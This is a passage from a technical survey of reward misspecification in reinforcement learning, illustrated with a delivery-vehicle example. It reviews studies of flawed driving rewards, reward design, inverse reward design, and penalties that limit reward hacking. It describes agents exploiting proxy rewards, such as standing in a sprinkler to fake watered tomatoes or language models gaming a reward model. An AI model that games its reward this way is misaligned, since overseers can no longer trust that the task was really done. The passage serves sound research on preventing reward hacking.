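To test the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. One of the ten rewards came from a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible. Under seven of the other nine, the crash scored higher than the parked car.

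Here are the totals for four of the nine, with the signs reversed to make them costs:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 2,342 | 120 | 31.4 |
| Crossing a junction | 10.1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Driving through a simulated town | −501 | 0 | −1,003 |
| Using a roundabout | −601.5 | 50 | −1,225 |

In the simulated town, each metre of progress adds 1 to the reward. According to Knox and colleagues, wrecking the car completely subtracts 0.00002, the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of progress. The reward for the 500 metres before the crash therefore outweighs all the penalties for the crash.

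The rewards for the crowd and the junction put the crash last, as they should. To find out how much risk they accept, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. Let p be the probability that a trip ends in a safe arrival instead of a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected cost when

p × (cost of arrival) + (1 − p) × (cost of crash) = cost of parking

Rearranging gives the number of safe arrivals per crash:

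p/(1 − p) = (crash − parking)/(parking − arrival)

For the crowd, this is (2,342 − 120)/(120 − 31.4), or about 25.1. A safe trip covers 40 metres and a crash happens halfway through a trip, so the total distance is 25.6 trip lengths, or 1.02 km per collision. If the car can drive further than that between collisions, driving scores better than staying parked. The paper's appendix lists 515.71 for the crash, but the reward function gives 2,342, and only that figure leads to the paper's answer of 1.02 km. For the junction, where a trip is about 20 metres long, the threshold is 0.11 km per collision.

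For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes by multiplying the US collision rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, the one for the crowd, would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

These are rough estimates. Knox and colleagues had to assume the speed and length of some trips, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Applying the junction paper's discount factor of 0.99 raises its indifference point from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km. The time limit matters more, because it determines the cost of staying parked. Halving the limit for the crowd to 60 seconds would raise its indifference point to 3.2 km. Neither change comes close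 to closing a gap of 2,000.

An indifference point shows what a vehicle would do when no safe route is available, for example in thick fog, when many human drivers would stay at home. It doesn't predict how often a trained vehicle will crash. Even with the correct collision cost of 2,000, the delivery vehicle would accept a 4.5% chance of a collision on the short route if its only alternative were the depot. When the long route is also available, it takes that route, where the chance is 0.01%.

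### The objection to heavy penalties

The collision penalty would have to be about 4.5 million, nearly 2,000 times its current value, to require the car in the crowd to be as safe as the drunk teenager. One objection is that a beginner trained with this penalty would correctly learn that it drives too badly to set off, and so would never get enough practice to improve. The delivery vehicle has the same problem at a collision cost of 500,000, because a single early collision can keep it in the depot.

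Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping openly and carefully. They add that a lenient penalty works only for a learner at a particular skill level. As the learner improves, the penalty that discourages collisions without making the car stop has to rise, whereas the true cost of a collision does not depend on who is driving. They therefore suggest setting the true penalty first, starting training with a smaller one, and gradually raising it to the true value, so that the final policy is trained on the true cost.

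That is a sensible plan, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave it to future research to show that learners can cope with rewards that pass the checks.

### Reward design by trial and error

For eight of the driving papers, the researchers explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum, trained a learner, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer would notice a car that drove in circles. But a reward adjusted in this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads that the designer used. Designers probably train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find faults in the reward that the trials missed.

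*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

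The researchers first trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). With one reward, agents went without hunger for about 13,000 of 400,000 steps at 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, and the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward that works well with one algorithm may therefore work badly with another, so it is unfair to compare algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them.

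The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfitted, meaning that one of their discarded rewards did substantially better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is lenient, because a single better result is enough and some of those results may be due to chance.

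Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout. Of the rewards, 83% were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. In the harder layout of the smaller grid, the walk from water to food takes nine steps, and the agent has only about a 39% chance of completing it without becoming thirsty again.

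Booth and colleagues traced many of the errors to how participants chose reward values. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, a reasonable score for a middling state. But the learner adds up rewards over time and can collect 0.3 repeatedly by standing at the water and drinking, so the optimal policy was to drink forever. Another participant warned aloud against this mistake, yet the reward function the paper reports for that participant gives 0.5 for the same state and fails when the food and water are far apart.

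Booth and colleagues recommend writing two separate reward functions, one to state the problem and one to help a particular algorithm learn. A researcher can then tune the second freely and judge the results by the first. Their study used only one small task, in which the true aim was easy to write down, whereas the aim of driving is difficult to state.

### Automatic design and automatic checks

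More recently, researchers have had language models write reward functions. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted the faults in rewards from two such systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks for robot hands. About 21% of Eureka's rewards and 13% of URDP's gave the learner no useful signal, so it learned almost nothing. Another 10% of Eureka's and 5% of URDP's let it score well while failing the task. The paper proposes a competing method, so its counts need independent confirmation, but they suggest that rewards written by language models still need to be checked.

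Automating the checks has proved difficult. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from the eight manual checks. It describes some of these as impractical for real driving, because nobody can work through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad behaviour. It suggests starting from programs that generate critical traffic scenarios.

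*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had already built a search of this kind. Its program looks for environments where the designer's answer would reveal the most about the true reward, and the designer then revises the reward for those environments. In tests with a simulated designer, the program found better rewards than random selection or a rule that picked difficult-looking environments. In one revealing case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped that environment.

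A designer can also measure agreement over many comparisons instead of checking them one at a time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward's ranking of sets of trips matches a person's ranking. According to the paper, the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what she believes.

### The specified cost as evidence

In Booth and colleagues' experiment, many rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that designers make this kind of mistake. The learner treats the specified cost as evidence about the true cost, but only for the situations in which the designer tested it.

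Suppose a designer with true cost c writes a cost ĉ for a test environment, where it produces the policy π_ĉ. In cost terms, the method assumes that she writes ĉ with probability

P(ĉ | c) ∝ exp( −β V_c(π_ĉ) )

V_c(π_ĉ) is the true total cost of that policy in the test environment, and β measures how good she is at designing costs. At β = 0 she writes costs at random. As β grows, she becomes ever more likely to choose one that produces the best behaviour there. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true cost:

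P(c | ĉ) ∝ P(c) × exp( −β V_c(π_ĉ) ) / Σ exp( −β V_c(π_ĉ′) )

P(c) is the probability of c beforehand, and the sum runs over all the costs ĉ′ that she might have written.

For example, suppose the designer set the delivery vehicle's collision cost at 500 when the short route was closed and the vehicle could only take the long route or stay parked. The true cost might be 500, 2,000 or 1,000,000, each equally likely beforehand, and she might have written any of the three. The vehicle would have taken the long route if she had written 500 or 2,000, and stayed parked if she had written 1,000,000.

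| Possible true collision cost | Long route | Stay parked | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.05 | 100 | 45% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 20.2 | 100 | 45% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 120 | 100 | 10% | 2 in a billion |

The designer set the cost at 500, but the method assigns the same probability to a true cost of 2,000, because both would have produced the same behaviour in her test. It assigns a lower probability to 1,000,000, because a designer with that true cost would have wanted the vehicle to stay parked.

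A vehicle that treated 500 as the true cost would take the short route when it opens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw several possible true costs from the calculated probabilities and choose the plan whose worst total cost across the draws is lowest. At β = 1, the draws contain only 500 and 2,000. The worst totals are 30 for the short route, 20.2 for the long route and 100 for the depot, so the vehicle takes the long route.

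At β = 0.1, a set of 20 draws has about an 87% chance of including 1,000,000. If it does, the worst total for the long route rises to 120, and the vehicle stays parked. This result depends partly on the reference point from which the planner measures costs. If it measures every plan relative to the long route, that route scores zero under all three possibilities. Staying parked can be 79.95 worse than the long route and the short route 9,890 worse, so the vehicle takes the long route. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared reference points, the one based on the behaviour in the designer's test environment worked best. In this example, that behaviour is taking the long route.

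The main experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" used a grid called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross a map that was 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the specified reward literally. The method also helped when lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another, because the robot preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

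In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the designer had fitted her reward directly to those measurements. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method works only if the true cost, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the robot considers. It also has to solve a planning problem for each cost the designer might have written, which limits it to small environments. The experiments had no human designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the idea and tested it with human participants, who wrote a separate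 reward for each environment so they didn't have to find one that worked in all of them. A program then combined these rewards into probabilities for the true reward.

### Asking about expected behaviour

Worst-case planning is one way to deal with doubt about the true cost, and asking the designer is another. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) argues that the questions should be about behaviour instead of costs. A designer usually begins with expectations, such as "reach the customer" and "stay off the flower bed", and writes a cost that she thinks will lead the agent to meet them. The paper expresses each expectation as a bound on how often the agent visits certain states. A cost is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real environment violates an expectation.

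The designer's only mistake may be about the environment. In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, one of two switches leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor has confused them. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the unsafe one. They conclude that a single true reward may not exist. But the example works only if the reward is for pressing a particular switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would be correct whichever switch led there, which is a good reason to specify outcomes instead of actions.

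The method assumes that the program has a model of the environment as the designer believes it to be. The program computes which policies would be optimal in that model under the specified cost, then makes two lists. The first contains every state that none of those policies visits, since the designer may want the agent to avoid it. The second contains every state that all of them visit, since she may want the agent to go there. The program then searches for a plan that avoids the states on the first list and visits those on the second in the real environment. If it can't find one, it queries her about the states that rule out such a plan, updates the lists and searches again.

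For example, suppose the delivery vehicle's designer thinks that a fence surrounds the park, but the fence has a gap. She believes no policy can cross the flower bed, so the bed goes on the list of places to avoid. The vehicle can still reach the customer by road, so it takes the road without asking her anything. If roadworks later close the road, it has to ask whether it must avoid the flower bed. A learner that took the cost function literally would have driven through the gap on the first day.

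Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took under four minutes. An earlier query method solved none of the problems within half an hour. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new method is guaranteed to violate none. But this comparison favors the new method, because the researchers replaced the probability calculation in inverse reward design with fixed rewards based on the two lists, and their version could not ask questions. The new method's questions were also answered by a program that knew the right answers, whereas real designers may answer wrongly.

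The plans may also be wasteful. The search minimises conflicts with the two lists and ignores the specified cost, so a slow plan that meets the expectations scores the same as a quick one.

### Errors in learned costs

A program can also learn the whole cost function from people's choices between pairs of trips or from how they drive. Engineers usually test such a function on data similar to its training data, but a function that does very well on this test can still produce a bad policy.

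Neither logs of careful drivers' trips nor comparisons between those trips may reveal a wrong collision cost. Suppose a panel compares 10,000 pairs of trips on the delivery vehicle's long route and prefers the quicker trip unless one of them ends in a collision. Only about two pairs will include a collision, so a learned cost that ignores collisions will agree with the panel on about 99.98% of the pairs, yet the vehicle will still take the short route. If the panel also compared 1,000 trips on the short route, it would see about ten collisions.

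Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers costs from demonstrations, needs a model of how people's behaviour follows from their costs. It may assume that people always choose the best action, or that they choose better actions more often. Under either assumption, different costs can lead to the same behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes to the rewards for particular next states that leave each action's expected reward unchanged. Shaping depends on the discount factor, and the expected rewards depend on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are equivalent under one set of assumptions about these may conflict under another.

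A small error in the discount factor can make an inferred cost function produce the wrong policy. Suppose a program assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and infers the delivery vehicle's true cost plus two extra charges, 10,000 for leaving the depot and 100 for each step spent there. At 0.99, staying forever adds 100/0.01 = 10,000, the same as leaving at once, so the extra charges don't affect the best policy and no demonstration can rule them out. If the correct discount factor is 0.98, staying forever adds only 100/0.02 = 5,000, and the vehicle never leaves. Even at 0.989, staying adds about 9,091, which is still low enough to keep the vehicle in the depot. A program designed to favor small numbers would probably not infer such an odd cost, but the drivers' demonstrations are not the source of that preference.

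A wrong assumption about transitions can also distort the inferred cost. Suppose the program observes a careful driver taking the long route and assumes that the collision risk on the short route is 0.1% instead of 1%. To explain why she accepts ten extra steps, the program has to infer a collision cost of at least 10/(0.001 − 0.0001), or about 11,100. With the correct risk, any collision cost above 1,010 would have explained her choice. If the vehicle later uses the inflated cost with the correct risk and roadworks close the long route, it stays parked when it should take the short route.

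Better models of human behaviour may reduce such errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and co-workers in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Psychologists have found, for example, that people don't discount future rewards by the constant factor γ that most programs assume. A program could try to learn the behavioural model along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some useless solutions always fit a single stream of behaviour, even if the program is designed to favour simple explanations.

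Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one. They add that nearly all of their checks also work on learned rewards, because they don't depend on where a reward came from. In the example with the extra charges, comparing the total discounted cost of a safe delivery with that of staying parked, at the discount factor the vehicle will use, would reveal the error before the vehicle drove anywhere.

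## Limiting how far a policy can exploit a wrong cost

A designer who suspects that her cost function is wrong but can't find the error can leave it unchanged and restrict the learner, usually by keeping it close to behaviour she already knows. Early stopping is a crude way to do this. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) developed a more precise method in *Correlated Proxies*. It starts from the observation that designers imagine typical behaviour and pick a cost that suits it. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, but not once a car parks on the slip road.

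### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as human drivers or an existing controller. A specified cost counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true cost (with correlation r) across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a higher true cost than the reference policy.

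Suppose each delivery is a single decision, and the company's drivers take the long route on 90% of trips, take the short route on 5% and stay parked on 5%. If the collision cost is specified as 500 instead of 2,000, the drivers' average cost per trip is 23.8 under the specified cost and 24.7 under the true one. The correlation between the two costs is 0.98, mainly because parking has a very high cost under both. A learner that minimises the specified cost always takes the short route, which has a true cost of 30. This is worse than the drivers' average, so it counts as reward hacking despite the high correlation.

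Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the reference. Let G_ĉ be the new policy's saving under the specified cost, measured in standard deviations of that cost under the reference policy, and let G_c be the same for the true cost. Then

G_c ≥ (1/r) [ G_ĉ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to 1:

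χ² = Σ d_new(s, a)² / d_ref(s, a) − 1

It is zero when the policies visit everything equally often. The bound applies only if the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy doesn't.

The proof starts by measuring both costs in standard deviations and subtracting r times the true cost from the specified one. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The specified saving can therefore exceed r times the true saving by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

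The learner then minimises the specified cost plus a penalty λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the specified cost. For the drivers above, λ is about 3.2. The savings below are relative to their average trip.

| Policy | Specified saving | Penalty | Guaranteed true saving | Actual true saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short route | 8.8 | 14.1 | −5.4 | −5.3 |
| Always long route | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
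| Short 7%, long 93% | 4.1 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The last row shows the best policy under the penalised cost. Its true cost is 20.9, much lower than the drivers' 24.7 and close to the minimum of 20.2, even though the collision cost is still wrong by 1,500.

However, the designer has to know r, which depends on the true cost she couldn't write down. If she assumed a correlation of 0.999 instead of 0.98, λ would fall to 0.8 and the vehicle would take the short route on every trip. For a cost learned from data, the test error helps a little, because r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true cost's variance.

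The bound doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy beats the reference on both costs, but no policy has a guaranteed saving above zero. In these problems, optimising the bound prevents hacking but achieves nothing else.

### Similar actions, different places

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's word probabilities and those of an earlier version. In tasks with many steps, though, small changes in a policy's action probabilities can add up to a large change in which states it reaches.

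Suppose the vehicle drives beside a soft verge and gets permanently stuck if it drifts off the road. The specified cost counts only fuel, so it is low for a stuck vehicle. The reference policy has a 1% chance of drifting off at each step, and a new policy has a 2% chance. With γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time on the road is 0.01/(1 − 0.99p), where p is the probability of staying on the road for another step.

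| | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the road, per step | 99% | 98% |
| Share of time on the road | 50% | 34% |
| Share of time stuck | 50% | 66% |

The chi-squared divergence between the action probabilities, averaged over the new policy's time, is about 0.003. The divergence between the shares of time is 0.11, about 33 times as large. This ratio grows with longer horizons. At γ = 0.999, with drift probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the shares of time on the road are still about a half and a third, but the divergence between the action probabilities is a tenth as large.

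Laidlaw and colleagues use the same construction to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They also observed the effect in the diabetes simulator, where a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

One reason to prefer chi-squared to KL divergence is that it more heavily penalises states the reference policy rarely visits. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, each visit adds 999 to the chi-squared divergence but only 6.9 (ln 1,000) to the KL divergence. For a language model that writes a single answer to a prompt, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters.

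The learner can't calculate occupancy measures directly in a large problem, so a second neural network learns to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output is used to estimate the ratio of the learner's occupancy measure to the reference policy's. The learner receives an extra stage cost wherever that ratio is high.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators from Pan and colleagues' experiment. In the diabetes task, they made health the true objective and money the proxy, reversing the earlier version. They added a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. They also tested a language model trained against a small reward model, with a much larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policies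 included one that imitated a standard model of human driving and another based partly on real governments' pandemic strategies.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
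| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every learner did much worse than its reference policy. The occupancy penalty recovered about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Penalising occupancy mattered more than which divergence was used. The best result in the pandemic task (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the states visited.

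These figures overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers tried several weights for each and reported the one with the best true reward. In traffic, a quarter of the best chi-squared weight gave a median of about −54, nearly as bad as using no penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose a weight this way. They also found that the original method's policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never visits, because the network that estimates the ratio was trained too little. Training that network more reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns.

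Their own method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward with a given correlation. In the notation above, its guaranteed saving is

r G_ĉ − √((1 − r²)(χ² − G_ĉ²))

which is slightly tighter than the original bound. For the vehicle that always takes the long route, the guarantee rises from 2.7 to 2.8. In experiments the new policies had better worst-case returns at competitive true rewards. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case return it produced, with values from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in diabetes. This avoids using the true reward, but each r allows a different set of rewards, so it is hard to say which worst case a designer should care about. They acknowledge this problem.

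### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Some learners restrict themselves without anyone intending it. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded steps, so the learner cannot try anything new. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tests learners on such data with the rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward quickly without falling. Learners with the wrong rewards often hopped much better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than learners with the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, though none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

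Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 learners with five algorithms and found that a wrong cost did not produce a bad policy on many tasks, though not all.

Their explanation begins with the pessimism of offline algorithms, which assign low values to actions that lead outside the data because the learner can't know what would happen there. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore behaves as if it were solving a constrained Markov decision process that forbids leaving the data. It uses the reward only to choose among policies that satisfy this constraint.

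The second part is a bias in the data. Recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so long recordings come from good hopping. A policy that stays within the data indefinitely therefore has to keep hopping. Plain imitation lacks this long-term incentive because it copies actions in the data even when they lead to a state where the recordings end. The researchers also removed the final transitions of recordings from the hopping and walking data before training on wrong rewards, which probably strengthened the effect by putting falls outside the data.

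The theory requires the data to cover everything the best policy does. It also requires every policy that stays within the data, or at least every such policy the wrong reward would favour, to be nearly as good as the best one. This second condition can easily fail. If the delivery vehicle's log contains only trips on the long route, a pessimistic learner takes that route even with a collision cost of zero. But if the log also contains days in the depot and the costs have the wrong sign, the learner stays parked.

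In the experiments, learners with wrong rewards generally did worse than learners with the true reward when the data came from a mixture of policies, which offered several ways to stay within the recordings. More varied data can therefore make the policy worse when the reward is unreliable. The recordings of a simulated cheetah all lasted 1,000 steps however well it ran, and in most cases learners with wrong rewards at best imitated the data. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, failed almost completely on the walking robot with wrong rewards.

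A designer can use the effect deliberately. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the remaining data. These algorithms performed about as well as the best specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved circling, where other methods also struggled.

### Forecasting what a new experience will teach

A learner that keeps exploring can't rely on a fixed data set. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, control which experiences it may learn from. Their learner has a value function and a model that predicts rewards, both trained at first on data without any hacking. It then handles each new experience as follows:

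1. It takes a step and records the state, action, reward and next state.
2. If the reward is close to the model's prediction, it stores the record and trains as usual.
3. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains them for the same number of updates, one with the new record and one without.
4. It simulates both copies for n steps from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model and value function.
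5. It stores the record if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the record and restarts the episode.

The score is

Σₜ γᵗ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, aₙ), with t running from 0 to n − 1

where r̂ is the predicted reward and Q̂ the estimated value of everything after step n.

Suppose a faulty sensor in the delivery vehicle registers a delivery whenever the vehicle brakes hard. The first time this happens, the reward is far higher than predicted. The copy trained on this record learns to brake hard repeatedly. The current reward model predicts no reward for braking, so it gives the copy a low score, and the learner discards the record. A record of an unexpectedly quick road would pass the test, because the copy trained on it would deliver more parcels.

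The copies need enough training for the new record to change their behaviour. Comparing the policy before and after a single update was unreliable because the value function and reward model already favoured the hack by the time the policy changed.

If the score is always within ε of the true return, the method rejects every record that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With exact simulation, ε combines the largest errors of the reward model and the value function just as a planner's error combines those of its stage cost and terminal value. Most of the grid worlds used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. With these values, a reward error of 0.1 per step would make ε about 1.6 even if the value function were perfect, and the method could in principle accept a record that lowers the true return by about 3.1. Opryshko and colleagues expect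 the real margin to be smaller because both copies' scores have much the same errors.

They tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to collect false rewards. A robot arm, for example, received a bonus of 50 for holding still in one small region for 15 steps. In all seven tasks, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, with the simulated cheetah taking 272 minutes instead of 65.

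The forecasts may contribute less than these results suggest. When the researchers froze the reward model after its initial training and accepted every record, the learner still performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Only one of the other two tasks allowed a fair comparison, and in that task the frozen model failed badly while the full method did not.

Without the initial training, the method hacked as much as an ordinary learner in every case. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected the first data in versions without the hack, which a designer can build only if she already knows the hack. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the false rewards. In the tomato task, the method also needed a simulation that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. Detection became less reliable when the researchers increased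 the number of supervisors displayed in another grid world from one to ten, a purely visual change.

The method also can't correct an error that the reward model has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues say it wouldn't have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling if the model had learned to assign value to the targets. For the same reason, the method wouldn't correct a collision cost of 500 that was in the delivery vehicle's data from the start.

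### Restraint against improvement

Any limit tied to known behaviour restricts a much better new policy as well as a new hack, at least at first. Suppose a tunnel opens that takes the delivery vehicle 5 steps with no risk, and the drivers use it on one trip in a thousand. Always using it would reduce the specified cost by 18.8 per trip and the true cost by 19.7, more than any other change. But the occupancy penalty for always using it would be about 100, so the vehicle would use the tunnel on well under 1% of trips.

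Opryshko and colleagues tested how often this conflict arises in four grid worlds. In each, they compared a safe but imperfect reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the last above the other two. With a chi-squared penalty and policies that acted randomly 5% of the time, such a weight existed in six of ten runs in one grid world, four in another, three in the tomato task and none in the fourth.

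The tomato result seems inconsistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' success on a version of the same task, but the difference probably comes from the reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then replaced 10% of its actions with random ones, so it was already close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues took theirs from a version of the task without the hack, and it had more to learn. The comparison of three policies is also a demanding test, because a penalty can be useful without leading to the best policy. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty prevented a disaster but gained little else, which may be acceptable to a government.

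The protection a limit gives also depends on the behaviour it preserves. Suppose the company's drivers had taken the short route on 95% of trips and stayed parked on the rest, at an average true cost of 33.5. A vehicle that always takes the short route costs 30, so it improves on this reference and doesn't count as reward hacking, although its regret is 9.8 per trip. An offline learner has the same weakness. Li and colleagues warn that if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward won't lead to the right behaviour.
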